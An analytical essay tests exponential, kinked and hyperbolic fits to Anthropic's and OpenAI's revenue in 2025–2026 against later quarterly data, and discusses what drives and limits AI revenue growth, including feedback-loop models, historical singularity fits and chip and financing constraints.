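Epoch AI fitted an exponential to each company's run-rate revenue, starting from the date when that company first reported $1 billion. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4x a year (90% interval 3.3x to 3.6x) and Anthropic's grew 10x (8x to 12x), with R² values of 0.99 and 0.98. If extended, the two lines cross in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. The interval reflects only the scatter of the data around the lines.

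The kinked exponential, which BIC favoured by 7 to 1, had Anthropic's revenue growing 7x a year after July 2025 and moved the crossover to December 2026.

The later date matched a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In an interview for a December 2025 cover story, which Fortune (2026) later quoted, he said that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's "a year from now" was maybe the most likely outcome. Both companies were planning internally for slower growth than either fit implied. Epoch cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2x in 2026 and that Anthropic projected 4x or less. In October 2025, Anthropic was targeting a 2026 run rate of $20 billion in the base case and $26 billion in the best case, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026*.

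Epoch's analysis is undated, but Epoch most likely made the fit in January or February 2026. The analysis treats growth in 2026 as still to come, and its interval for the crossover starts in February 2026. It also finds that Anthropic's revenue growth has recently slowed. It could not have found this after 6 April, when Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

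Anthropic passed OpenAI only weeks later. The two companies had a combined run rate of around $55 billion at the end of March, according to You and Bye. Anthropic accounted for about $30 billion of that, which leaves about $25 billion for OpenAI. The software developer Simon Willison, who collects Anthropic's announcements, noted a run rate above $47 billion in May (Willison (2026)), and by 29 May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic was ahead in revenue. Counting OpenAI's cloud sales gross, as Anthropic counts its own, could have delayed the crossover by a few weeks, but not past May.

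Anthropic overtook OpenAI four or five months before the date projected from the simple exponentials and about eight months before the date from the kinked fit. However, the simple fit's 90% interval contained the true date.

The run rates that Anthropic announced or the press reported show what went wrong. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* gives the early figures, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives the latest. The growth rates in the table are approximate because the dates of the run rates are approximate.

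| Period | Anthropic's run rate | Growth, as a yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024–May 2025 | $1 billion to $3 billion | 14x |
| May–December 2025 | $3 billion to $9 billion | 6.6x |
| December 2025–early April 2026 | $9 billion to $30 billion | about 100x |
| Early April–July 2026 | $30 billion to $65 billion | about 11x |
| July–September 2026 | $65 billion to $71 billion | 1.7x |
| September–October 2026 | $71 billion to $81 billion | 4.9x |

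Anthropic's revenue growth did slow in the second half of 2025. Revenue tripled in five months and then took seven months to triple again, a rate close to Epoch's 7x a year. But the slower growth lasted only about half a year, and very few data points can have followed the break. Apart from the year-end figure, the main ones were $5 billion in August, from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, and nearly $7 billion in October, from Liberal.gr. The 7 to 1 odds describe how well two curves fit past revenue, not how likely the newer growth rate is to continue.

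Growth of 7x a year from $9 billion at the end of 2025 gives $46 billion by the end of October 2026, and 10x gives $61 billion. The actual figure was $81 billion. Over the 22 months from $1 billion to $81 billion, growth averaged 11x a year, which is inside Epoch's interval for the simple exponential. That match is partly luck, since the growth rate ranged from under 2x to about 100x during the period. Still, the longer trend predicted revenue better, and an analyst who finds a recent break in a handful of points would do well to publish forecasts both with and without it.

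### Adding the two companies together

You and Bye combined the two companies' revenue to remove the effect of Anthropic catching up with a larger rival. The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and, scaled up to a full year, 7.5x in 2026.

These rates look super-exponential. Regressing log growth on log level over the three periods gives a growth exponent p of 1.21 and a singularity in August 2028. But when one company grows faster than the other, the growth rate of their combined revenue rises even if neither company's own rate does, as with the hyperscalers' combined spending. Suppose OpenAI starts 2025 at $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $1 billion, and each keeps growing at the rate Epoch fitted.

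| | Start of 2025 | Start of 2026 | Start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at 3.4x a year | $5.5 billion | $18.7 billion | $63.6 billion |
| Anthropic, at 10x a year | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Total | $6.5 billion | $28.7 billion | $163.6 billion |
| Growth of the total over the year | | 4.4x | 5.7x |
| Anthropic's share | 15% | 35% | 61% |

If w is Anthropic's share, and g_A and g_O are the two companies' log growth rates, the total's growth rate is

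g = w g_A + (1 − w) g_O

and it rises at a speed of

dg/dt = w(1 − w)(g_A − g_O)²

The difference in growth rates is squared, so the acceleration is never negative, and the growth rate of a sum of exponentials can only rise or stay the same. If Anthropic's revenue grows 10x a year and OpenAI's grows 3.4x, their growth rates differ by 1.08 in natural log terms. The log growth rate of their combined revenue then rises by 0.15 a year when Anthropic's share is 15%. This acceleration peaks at 0.29 when the companies have equal revenue, then fades as Anthropic's share rises further. The total never grows faster than 10x a year.

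Fitting the growth equation to the totals in the table would give p = 1.10 and a singularity in 2032, although nothing in the process that generated the data has a singularity.

To show how much of the real acceleration this accounts for, the next table extends the constant-rate example back to the start of 2024 and forward to mid-August 2026.

| Period | Combined growth, observed | With constant company rates |
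|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1x | 3.8x |
| 2025 | 4.7x | 4.4x |
| 2026 to August, as a yearly multiple | 7.5x | 5.4x |

In logs, observed growth rose by 0.88 from the first period to the last, compared with 0.36 in the constant-rate example. The changing mix therefore explains about 40% of the acceleration. This estimate depends on Epoch's 10x figure, which comes mostly from 2025 data, and would change somewhat with a different constant rate.

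The rest came from Anthropic, whose run rate grew at about 30x a year from January to July 2026. OpenAI's growth slowed to a little under 3x a year over the same months, and it was uneven. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had a sluggish start to the year, and that its annualised revenue then jumped 35% in under two months after the launch of GPT-5.6 in July.

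You and Bye saw signs that growth in the companies' combined revenue was already slowing. It nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. They warned against taking this literally, because the dates and amounts in each report are uncertain.

### Anthropic's revenue by quarter

Recognised revenue avoids most of that uncertainty. The best figures come from press reports of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic filed this updated prospectus for its stock-market listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November.

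Sacra's *Anthropic* gives revenue of $4.731 billion, $11.555 billion and $16.956 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. These add up to $33.242 billion, which matches the nine-month total in ABC Color. ABC Color also gives $1.382 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 has to be derived from the full-year figure of $4.59 billion in Mint. Subtracting the $2.545 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months leaves $2.045 billion. This is consistent with Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*, which puts growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 132%, implying about $2.04 billion for the quarter before.

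The next table shows these figures in the form needed for the regression of growth on level described earlier. The yearly growth rate g is four times each quarter's difference in logs.

| Interval | Revenue, $ billion | Multiple | g per year | Midpoint Y, $ billion | ln Y | ln g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 to Q4 2025 | 1.382 to 2.045 | 1.48x | 1.57 | 1.68 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Q4 2025 to Q1 2026 | 2.045 to 4.731 | 2.31x | 3.35 | 3.11 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
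| Q1 to Q2 2026 | 4.731 to 11.555 | 2.44x | 3.57 | 7.39 | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Q2 to Q3 2026 | 11.555 to 16.956 | 1.47x | 1.53 | 14.00 | 2.64 | 0.43 |

Suppose first that the analyst is working in August 2026 and has only the first three rows. The averages are 1.22 for ln Y and 0.98 for ln g. Multiplying each row's two deviations from these averages and adding up gives 0.581, and the squared deviations of ln Y add up to 1.107. The slope is 0.581/1.107, or 0.524, so p is 1.52. The fitted line is

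ln g = 0.339 + 0.524 ln Y

At the second quarter's revenue of $11.555 billion, ln Y is 2.447, and the line gives a growth rate of 5.06. The singularity is then

1 / (0.524 × 5.06) = 0.377 years

or about 138 days, after the middle of the second quarter. The middle of the quarter was 16 May, so the date is 30 September 2026.

At the middle of the third quarter, the same hyperbola gives revenue of more than $90 billion a quarter. An exponential, fitted as a straight line to the logs of the four revenues up to the second quarter, gives $21.4 billion. Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the exponential was 26% too high and the hyperbola gave more than five times the actual figure.

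Adding the fourth row, the slope becomes −0.002 and p is 1.00. One quarter has removed the singularity altogether.

Growth was not exponential here, although a p of 1.00 would normally mean that it was. Exponential growth would make the four values of g roughly equal, but they range from 1.53 to 3.57. The slope is flat because the two fast quarters fall between a slow quarter when revenue was small and another when it was large. Revenue rose 12-fold over the full year, but no single quarter grew at close to that pace.

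In August, the analyst could have seen from the standard errors that the estimate of p was very uncertain. With three points, the slope has a standard error of 0.32. Fitting the line leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter, so the 95% interval for p runs from about −2.6 to 5.6. With four points, it still runs from about −0.5 to 2.5. Even these intervals assume independent errors, although neighbouring growth rates are calculated using a shared quarter's revenue.

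The starting quarter also matters a great deal. Anthropic's revenue was $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, and $787 million in the second, according to Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, noticed that the company's original prospectus gave third-quarter 2026 revenue only as 86 times the figure for the end of 2024. Dividing the third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion by 86 gives about $197 million for the last quarter of 2024.

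| First quarter in the fit | p through Q2 2026 | Singularity date | p through Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.08 | spring 2030 | 0.96 |
| Q1 2025 | 1.14 | July 2028 | 0.95 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.34 | January 2027 | 1.01 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.52 | September 2026 | 1.00 |

Moving the start of the fit by three quarters moves the estimated singularity date by more than three years. The late start gives the highest p because it begins with the slow patch at the end of 2025, which makes the later growth look like acceleration. Epoch's kinked fit ended with the same slow patch, which made it look like a lasting slowdown. Judging by the quarters since, the slow patch appears to have been neither the start of an acceleration nor a lasting slowdown.

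The worked example's five quarters, which start in the third quarter of 2025, are convenient for showing the arithmetic. A forecast should use all eight quarters in the table, though even those give only seven growth rates.

### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. According to Cape Fear Advisors, this was the first quarter to add fewer dollars than the one before. The growth equation with p above zero cannot produce a smaller increase after a larger one, because dY/dt rises with Y. Either something outside the equation disturbed growth, or revenue has begun to follow an S-curve.

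The least favourable explanation for Anthropic is that demand is saturating. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, is near its limit, in which case growth could fall further. Hindustan Times reports that large customers such as Meta and Microsoft have been pushing staff towards in-house tools, and that many companies now limit what their engineers spend on AI. It also reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival product, has risen tenfold since early August. A customer who leaves for Codex slows Anthropic's growth without bringing the market closer to saturation, so not all of this evidence suggests that demand is saturating.

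The customer statistics in the prospectus are little help in detecting a recent slowdown. Financial Express reports more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950, and net revenue retention of around 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Both figures are measured over twelve months, so, like the running totals discussed earlier, they respond late to changes in demand and would look excellent even if demand had stalled in August.

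Anthropic itself points to a shortage of computing power. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quotes the company as saying that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" with more demand than it can serve. But revenue more than doubled in each of the two previous quarters under the same constraint, so the shortage would have to have worsened to explain the slower growth.

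Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on short-term capacity, which cost much more than capacity under multi-year agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing third-quarter revenue by The Tribune's figure of $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure gives $1.71. The compute bill grew by nearly 80% in three months, while revenue grew by 47%. High prices for scarce chips could explain the gap, but so could customers taking up the new capacity too slowly. Less than a third of compute in the first half of the year went to serving customers, so the split between research and sales could matter more than the total. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides that split.

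You and Bye suggested a third possibility in August, before the results came out. Coding agents may have become useful enough around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025 to cause a burst of adoption that would soon end. OpenAI's revenue had followed a similar pattern. It earned $28 million in 2022, reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023 after launching ChatGPT, and then its growth slowed to 3x in 2024.

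The quarterly figures fit this account fairly well. Revenue grew 1.48x in the quarter before the burst and 1.47x in the quarter after it. If the background rate is about 1.475x a quarter, or 4.7x a year, the two fast quarters in between added a one-time boost of about 2.6x. The longer series may also show an earlier wave. Starting from the end of 2024, the quarterly multiples are 1.9, 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 2.3, 2.4 and 1.5, and Claude Code first came out in early 2025. But any seven numbers can be described as waves after the fact, and this account can't be used to predict when the next wave will come.

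Two smaller effects may also have influenced revenue. According to Tom's Hardware, new models in September cut customers' costs by about 40% per task for Opus and 25% on typical workloads for the larger Fable model, partly through lower prices. Usage may therefore have grown faster than revenue. Some of Anthropic's sales also come from developers who train their own models on Claude's outputs (distillation). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that Anthropic has been trying to limit this practice and has not said how much revenue it brings in.

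In October, the run rate rose from about $71 billion to about $81 billion, or 14%. Three months at that rate would give 48% growth, almost exactly the third quarter's growth and close to the background rate under the explanation that the burst was temporary. October's growth makes a sudden collapse in demand unlikely, but it is weak evidence for anything else because it covers only one month, follows two slow ones, and is calculated from figures rounded to the nearest billion.

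The next quarterly figure could easily mislead, because quarterly totals average over three months and so show a change in pace late. If each run rate is one month's revenue times twelve, then $65 billion in July, about $68 billion in August and $71 billion in September add up to $17 billion of revenue, which matches the third quarter well. If growth of 14% a month continues to the end of the year, the same method gives about $23 billion for the fourth quarter. That is only 37% more than the third, and adding it to the five quarters of the worked example would lower p to about 0.8. Headlines would report a second slowdown, even though monthly growth had been much faster than in August and September.

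### Royal Ahold's hyperbola

In *Bubble, Critical Zone and the Crash of Royal Ahold*, Broekstra, Sornette and Zhou fitted a finite-time singularity to the sales of Ahold, a Dutch supermarket group. Its sales rose about sixfold in ten years under a chief executive determined to make it one of the largest food companies in the world. Ahold's shares lost 63% of their value on 24 February 2003, after the company was hit by accounting fraud at an American subsidiary and €13 billion of debt.

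Broekstra and colleagues had a mechanism in mind. A large company can afford more acquisitions, acquisitions raise its growth rate, and that makes it larger still. They wrote the growth rate as a constant plus a term that rises with sales, which leads to hyperbolic growth once sales are large enough. They then fitted

X = A + B(t_c − t)^m

to quarterly sales and earnings from 1991 to around the start of 2001, where t_c is the singularity date and m is negative. A separate version added a yearly cycle, because the last quarter was always by far the strongest.

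| Series | m | Approximate p | Singularity date | Singularity date with yearly cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −0.79 | 2.3 | May 2002 | April 2002 |
| Earnings | −0.95 | 2.1 | September 2002 | August 2004 |

The simpler fits put the singularity five to nine months before the crash, but the analysis was done after the crash, since it discusses accounts that Ahold corrected in October 2003. Adding a yearly cycle greatly improved the fit to earnings and moved that fit's singularity to a year and a half after the crash.

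The corrected accounts are stronger evidence against the hyperbola. On a log plot, Ahold's yearly sales follow one line up to 1995, with growth of about 11% a year, and a steeper one from 1995 to 1999, with growth of about 25%. The change came when the company began to include the sales of Stop & Shop, an American chain it had bought. Reported sales for 2000 and 2001 rose above the second line, which suggested that growth had accelerated again. After the corrections, both years fell back onto that line, as did 2002, the year in which the hyperbola fitted to sales reached infinity. The share price collapsed, but sales continued to grow exponentially.

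Broekstra and colleagues preferred the hyperbola because it needs fewer constants than several exponential segments. This is true for the uncorrected figures, which suggest two breaks. For the corrected figures, an exponential with one break has four constants, the same number as their hyperbola.

They read the singularity as a sign that the growth could not last and would end in a crash or possibly a smooth landing. The hyperbola fitted to Anthropic's revenue had its singularity on 30 September 2026, and the company's growth did change at about that time, without a crash in sales. Their reading is difficult to refute because it allows for either outcome, and it is not very informative because growth at the pace of early 2026 had to slow soon, whichever curve was fitted.

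## Extrapolating a fitted curve

A fitted curve becomes a forecast only when someone claims it will continue. To support that claim, a forecaster needs a mechanism that could sustain the growth, an account of what might limit it, and a record of how far off similar forecasts have been. The analysts who fitted a hyperbola to Royal Ahold's sales had a mechanism but no such record.

### The case for acceleration

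People who expect AI growth to speed up usually point to a feedback loop. As You and Bye describe it, better AI earns more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and compute makes better AI. Each new level of ability may also open a new market, as ChatGPT and later coding agents did. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) quotes an essay in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes a similar case. Altman says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, that lower prices lead to much more use, and that the value of a linear rise in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

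A short model shows when such a loop accelerates. Let C be a developer's installed compute and A the efficiency of its algorithms, so that AC is its effective compute. Suppose that revenue is proportional to (AC)^β, and that the developer spends a fixed share of revenue on chips at a constant price. Then

dC/dt = k(AC)^β

where k is a constant. If algorithms never improve, this is the growth equation with p = β. When doubling compute less than doubles revenue, β is below 1 and growth is sub-exponential.

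Research makes algorithms better. Suppose that A is proportional to the research input raised to the power m. While human researchers are in charge and compute limits their experiments, the input is C, and substituting A = C^m gives

p = β(1 + m)

If AI systems do the research, better algorithms also improve the researchers, so the input is AC. Solving A = (AC)^m for A gives A = C^(m/(1 − m)), and

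p = β/(1 − m)

When AI systems do the research, growth is hyperbolic if β + m is above 1, but diminishing returns cancel the acceleration if it is below 1.

| Returns to revenue, β | Returns to research, m | p with human researchers | p with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.22 | 1.38 |

In the third row, automating research turns sub-exponential growth into hyperbolic growth, even though neither kind of return changes. If m reached 1, algorithms would improve without limit on a fixed stock of chips. The model leaves out delays, so it overstates how quickly the loop would respond.

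*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises economic models of this kind because growth eventually slows if the returns are slightly below 1, but output accelerates towards infinity if they are slightly above 1. The criticism is fair for the distant future but matters less for a forecast of a few years. A quantity that starts out growing fourfold a year multiplies by about 660 in five years if p = 0.98, by 1,024 if p = 1 and by about 1,740 if p = 1.02.

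β and m are hard to measure. Hao and Merrill use Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x. If compute growth had caused all of the efficiency gains, m would be ln 3/ln 5, or 0.68, and p would exceed 1 for any β above 0.6, even with human researchers. But training compute has shown no lasting acceleration since 2010. One likely reason is that, until recently, revenue did not cover the cost of compute. In early 2025 Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute, so investors paid for most of its growth. Past data therefore can't be used to test a loop in which customers pay for compute growth.

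### The debate over long-run growth

Economists have argued about the same kind of loop over a much longer period. Roodman illustrates it with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. One more round takes output to 1,764, so output has grown by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49.

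Growth is steady in the economist Robert Solow's textbook model because he assumed that technology improves at a constant rate, regardless of output. Roodman argues that models of this type produce steady growth only when the modeler assumes it. When feedback from output to technology is added, growth normally accelerates.

That feedback has partly broken down. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that if new ideas get harder to find, even exponential growth needs an exponentially growing number of people, and growth can accelerate only if more output leads to more people. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) finds that the population growth rate rose in line with population until there were about 3 billion people, then fell. A model based on Michael Kremer's work matched the data while output above subsistence was small, but failed once that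 surplus reached about twice the subsistence level. By then, richer families had stopped having more children as their incomes rose. AI could restore the feedback, because a company can use revenue to buy chips that run more AI researchers.

Kremer fitted a hyperbola to population, with p of about 2, and Roodman fitted one to world output, with p of about 1.55. Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) instead described two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each period, and growth in each was about a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson concluded that this pattern "weakly suggests" a new period within the next century, with output doubling in days.

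Hanson's steps and Roodman's smooth curve are similar over the long run. If the growth rate rises a hundredfold each time output rises about three-hundredfold, then p − 1 is ln 100/ln 300 on average, and p is about 1.8. Each period would be about a hundredth as long as the one before, so over an endless sequence of periods, output would reach infinity at a finite date. The two give different forecasts for the next few decades, because Hanson's allows a long stretch of steady growth before the next jump.

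Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the early data can support either description. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no sign that growth was accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution, and thinks that a single transition around that time explains the evidence at least as well. In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but objected that three exponentials need more constants than a hyperbola and still fit the better data since 1500 badly.

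Roodman also replied to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, pointing out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output, which means p = 2, but any p above 1 leads to a singularity. He added that nobody can refute a curve without specifying how its errors should behave, because otherwise the error term can absorb any gap between the curve and the data. He nevertheless accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that the last episode may be over.

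Rejecting p = 2 therefore leaves the question of acceleration open, but Garfinkel's criticism of the data also applies to Roodman's 1.55. Recent data are far better and give less support to acceleration. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) has grown by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, which is p = 0 in the notation used here. Productivity is only one part of output, but Roodman's loop relies on it for acceleration.

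Hyperbolas fitted to economic history have also forecast poorly. Besides the one that reaches infinite world output in 2005, *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports one that reaches it in 1987.

### What could slow growth

You and Bye also give the ordinary reason to expect a slowdown, which is that companies run out of easy improvements, their products mature, and most people who want the product already have it. Revenue growth might then fall from 3x a year to 2x, later to 50%, and eventually to the 20–30% of large technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $105 billion in August 2026. If it tripled in the first year, doubled in the second, grew 50% in the third and then grew 25% a year, it would reach about $1.8 trillion in August 2032. If it tripled every year, it would reach about $77 trillion.

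The outcome depends on how much growth comes from progress and how much from diffusion, the spread of existing technology to new users. Diffusion slows once most potential customers have adopted a product. If every improvement in AI creates a new group of customers, each one delays the slowdown further, as in the stack of S-curves described earlier.

Chip supply would limit growth sooner. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5x a year. If the two companies' compute grows at that pace and their revenue triples each year, their revenue per unit of compute must rise 20% a year. If their revenue grows tenfold each year, it must rise fourfold a year. Moving chips from research to customers can help, but Anthropic already used nearly a third of its compute for customers in the first half of 2026. Using all of it for customers would provide a one-time increase of little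 more than threefold and would end the company's research. Electricity is also a constraint, since the trends in Pilz and colleagues' data would require 9 gigawatts for a single system by mid-2030.

Financing depends on revenue arriving in time. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, about a quarter of the five hyperscalers' expected capital expenditure in 2026. Shareholders and lenders are therefore funding investment before the revenue to justify it exists. The gap does not prove that the investment will fail, because some of the expenditure has nothing to do with AI and chips earn money for several years. If the hyperscalers' capital expenditure kept growing 72% a year, it would reach about $6.8 trillion in 2030, or 6% of today's world output.

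Roodman gives two reasons why even a true feedback loop would never reach infinity. New technology takes time to spread, but in the growth equation every improvement takes effect at once. Growth can also use up something it depends on. When he added natural resources to a simulated economy, explosive growth exhausted them and output collapsed.

### From $100 billion to the world economy

No industry can keep growing faster than the economy that contains it. World output is about $110 trillion a year, roughly 1,050 times the two companies' run rate in August. At a tripling every year, they would match it in

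ln(1,050)/ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years

or around the end of 2032. You and Bye do this sum with rounder numbers and get about six years. If world output grew 5% a year in the meantime, the date would move only about three months later.

| August of | Combined revenue, tripling yearly | Share of today's world output | Revenue added over the next year, as a share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $105 billion | 0.1% | 0.2% |
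| 2027 | $315 billion | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $945 billion | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 2029 | $2.8 trillion | 2.6% | 5% |
| 2030 | $8.5 trillion | 8% | 15% |
| 2031 | $26 trillion | 23% | 46% |

The size of the world economy hardly limits the two companies for the next two years. By 2030, they would have to draw a huge amount of spending away from other industries or make the world economy grow faster than it ever has. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* mentions a common definition of transformative AI as AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year, about ten times its present rate. If all the new revenue were extra output, it would raise world growth above 20% in the year starting in late 2030.

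You and Bye call the extrapolation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. Company revenue and world output are not strictly comparable, because world output counts only value added, while revenue also covers what a company pays suppliers for chips and electricity. The crossing date is also no evidence that AI will transform the economy, since any company that keeps growing faster than the world economy would eventually overtake it, whatever it sells. The calculation is useful because it shows that exponential revenue growth must slow within about six years unless AI radically changes the economy.

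### Does the spending pay?

Hao and Merrill ask how quickly a profit-maximising developer would increase its training spending. In their model, a developer with no competitors chooses the size of its AI model, the amount of training data and the quantity of output to sell. A larger AI model trained on more data is better, so customers pay more for its output, but it also costs more to train and run.

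Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on the growth of profitable training spending, assuming that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.37x a year and that algorithms become 3x as efficient. The limits depend mainly on γ, which describes how customers value quality. At γ = −1, the price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality, while at γ = 0 it rises only with the logarithm of quality.

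| How customers value quality | Limit if hardware keeps improving | Limit if hardware stalls |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to quality, γ = −1 | 7.59x a year | 4.66x a year |
| With its logarithm, γ = 0 | 4.11x a year | 3x a year |

The paper compares these limits with observed growth of 5x a year. With improving hardware, 5x is profitable only if γ is about −0.77 or lower, so customers' willingness to pay can diminish only slightly as quality rises. If hardware stops improving, 5x exceeds the limit in both cases. The margin in the most favourable case is thin. The paper's formula gives 4.8x, not 4.66x, with its assumed scaling exponent of 0.3.

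The comparison also mixes units, because the limits apply to dollars and the 5x is Epoch AI's estimate for computing operations. If each dollar buys 1.37x as much computing power each year as the year before, 5x growth in compute needs only 3.65x growth in spending, which is below both limits for improving hardware. Cottier and colleagues directly estimated that training costs grew 2.4x a year, which is below all four limits.

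A narrower version of the result for stalled hardware still holds. If the computing power a dollar buys stopped increasing, developers could keep compute growing 5x a year only by increasing their spending 5x a year, which would not be worth the money in this model. If they kept increasing spending at the present rate, compute growth would fall to between 2.4x and 3.65x a year. The paper therefore makes a good case that growth in training compute would slow if hardware stalled, but only a weak case that developers already overspend.

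Competition could change the result, since a developer may spend more than a monopolist would to avoid falling behind. Hao and Merrill also leave out AI that speeds up its own improvement, so their model does not show whether the loop described earlier in this section accelerates. A shortage of data would make the limits much tighter. Once a developer has used all its training data, better hardware lets it do the same run for less money, so the most profitable level of spending falls.

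### Replacing the calendar with a driver

All the curves so far use time as the explanatory variable, but the passage of time does not itself make revenue grow. A forecaster can instead relate revenue to a driver, such as compute or the ability of the best models, and forecast the driver separately.

The AI Futures Project does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. In its model, the leading developer's revenue has grown 10x for every 15 points on the index, and the index rises by a constant number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The model currently has the index rising by about 15 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

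Unlike a curve fitted to dates, a forecast based on the index can take account of events that change the rate of growth. If data centre construction slowed and the index rose by only 10 points a year, forecast revenue growth would fall from 10x to 4.6x a year. If AI sped up research, forecast revenue growth would rise.

The choice of driver matters because closely related measures of the same ability can behave quite differently, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows. A benchmark score cannot pass 100%, but the number of tasks a model completes per failure has no upper limit. Going from 98% to 99% adds one point to the score but halves the failures. If customers care about failures, revenue will appear to explode near 100% when regressed on the score. An index without a ceiling avoids this particular problem.

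But the capability index and the log of revenue have both risen almost in a straight line with time, so regressing one on the other again risks a spurious result. The regression mostly restates the calendar trend, since 15 points a year at 10x per 15 points is 10x a year. It can't be used to predict revenue if the index slowed, because the index has hardly slowed so far. If the index rises steadily, the relationship implies that revenue grows 1.7x to 1.8x every quarter, but Anthropic's quarterly multiples have ranged from under 1.5x to over 2.4x within the past year.

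The slope also depends on the company. From December 2024 to the summer of 2026, the index rose by about 18 points. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's run rate grew about 65-fold, or 10x per 10 index points, while OpenAI's grew about sevenfold, or 10x per 21 points. Both companies sold models near the frontier, so most of the difference must come from products, prices and customers that the index does not measure.

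The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the relationship leaves out profit margins and the share of compute that serves customers, and that it may not stay exponential. Its forecasters therefore set current growth by judgement at 5–7x a year instead of 10x, because they expect Anthropic to slow soon. The third-quarter slowdown later showed that this adjustment was sensible, but the adjustment affects the forecast more than the regression does. Starting from $65 billion, two years of 10x growth give $6.5 trillion, while 5–7x growth gives $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion. The adjustment removes at least half of the forecast, which the fitted relationship alone does not show.

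The project combines its revenue forecast with two others, based on time horizons and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, found it striking that all three gave him nearly the same date for automated coding. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the main parameters of all three. The project says its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but may still have favoured their existing views.

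### A forecasting procedure

Anthropic's eight quarterly revenue figures, from the end of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, are enough to show a full procedure but too few for a precise result. The forecaster first hides the latest data, which Epoch AI did not do when it matched GPT-4's compute, and then uses each curve to predict revenue two quarters ahead from earlier quarters alone. Outsiders could not have made these forecasts at the time because Anthropic published the figures later.

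Such a test is easy to run because, under the growth equation, Y^(1 − p) follows a straight line in time. For each value of p, the forecaster draws that line through the earliest and latest known quarters and extends it. For p = 1, the line goes through the logs of Y instead. A fourth candidate assumes that the trend has just changed and that the latest quarter's growth will continue.

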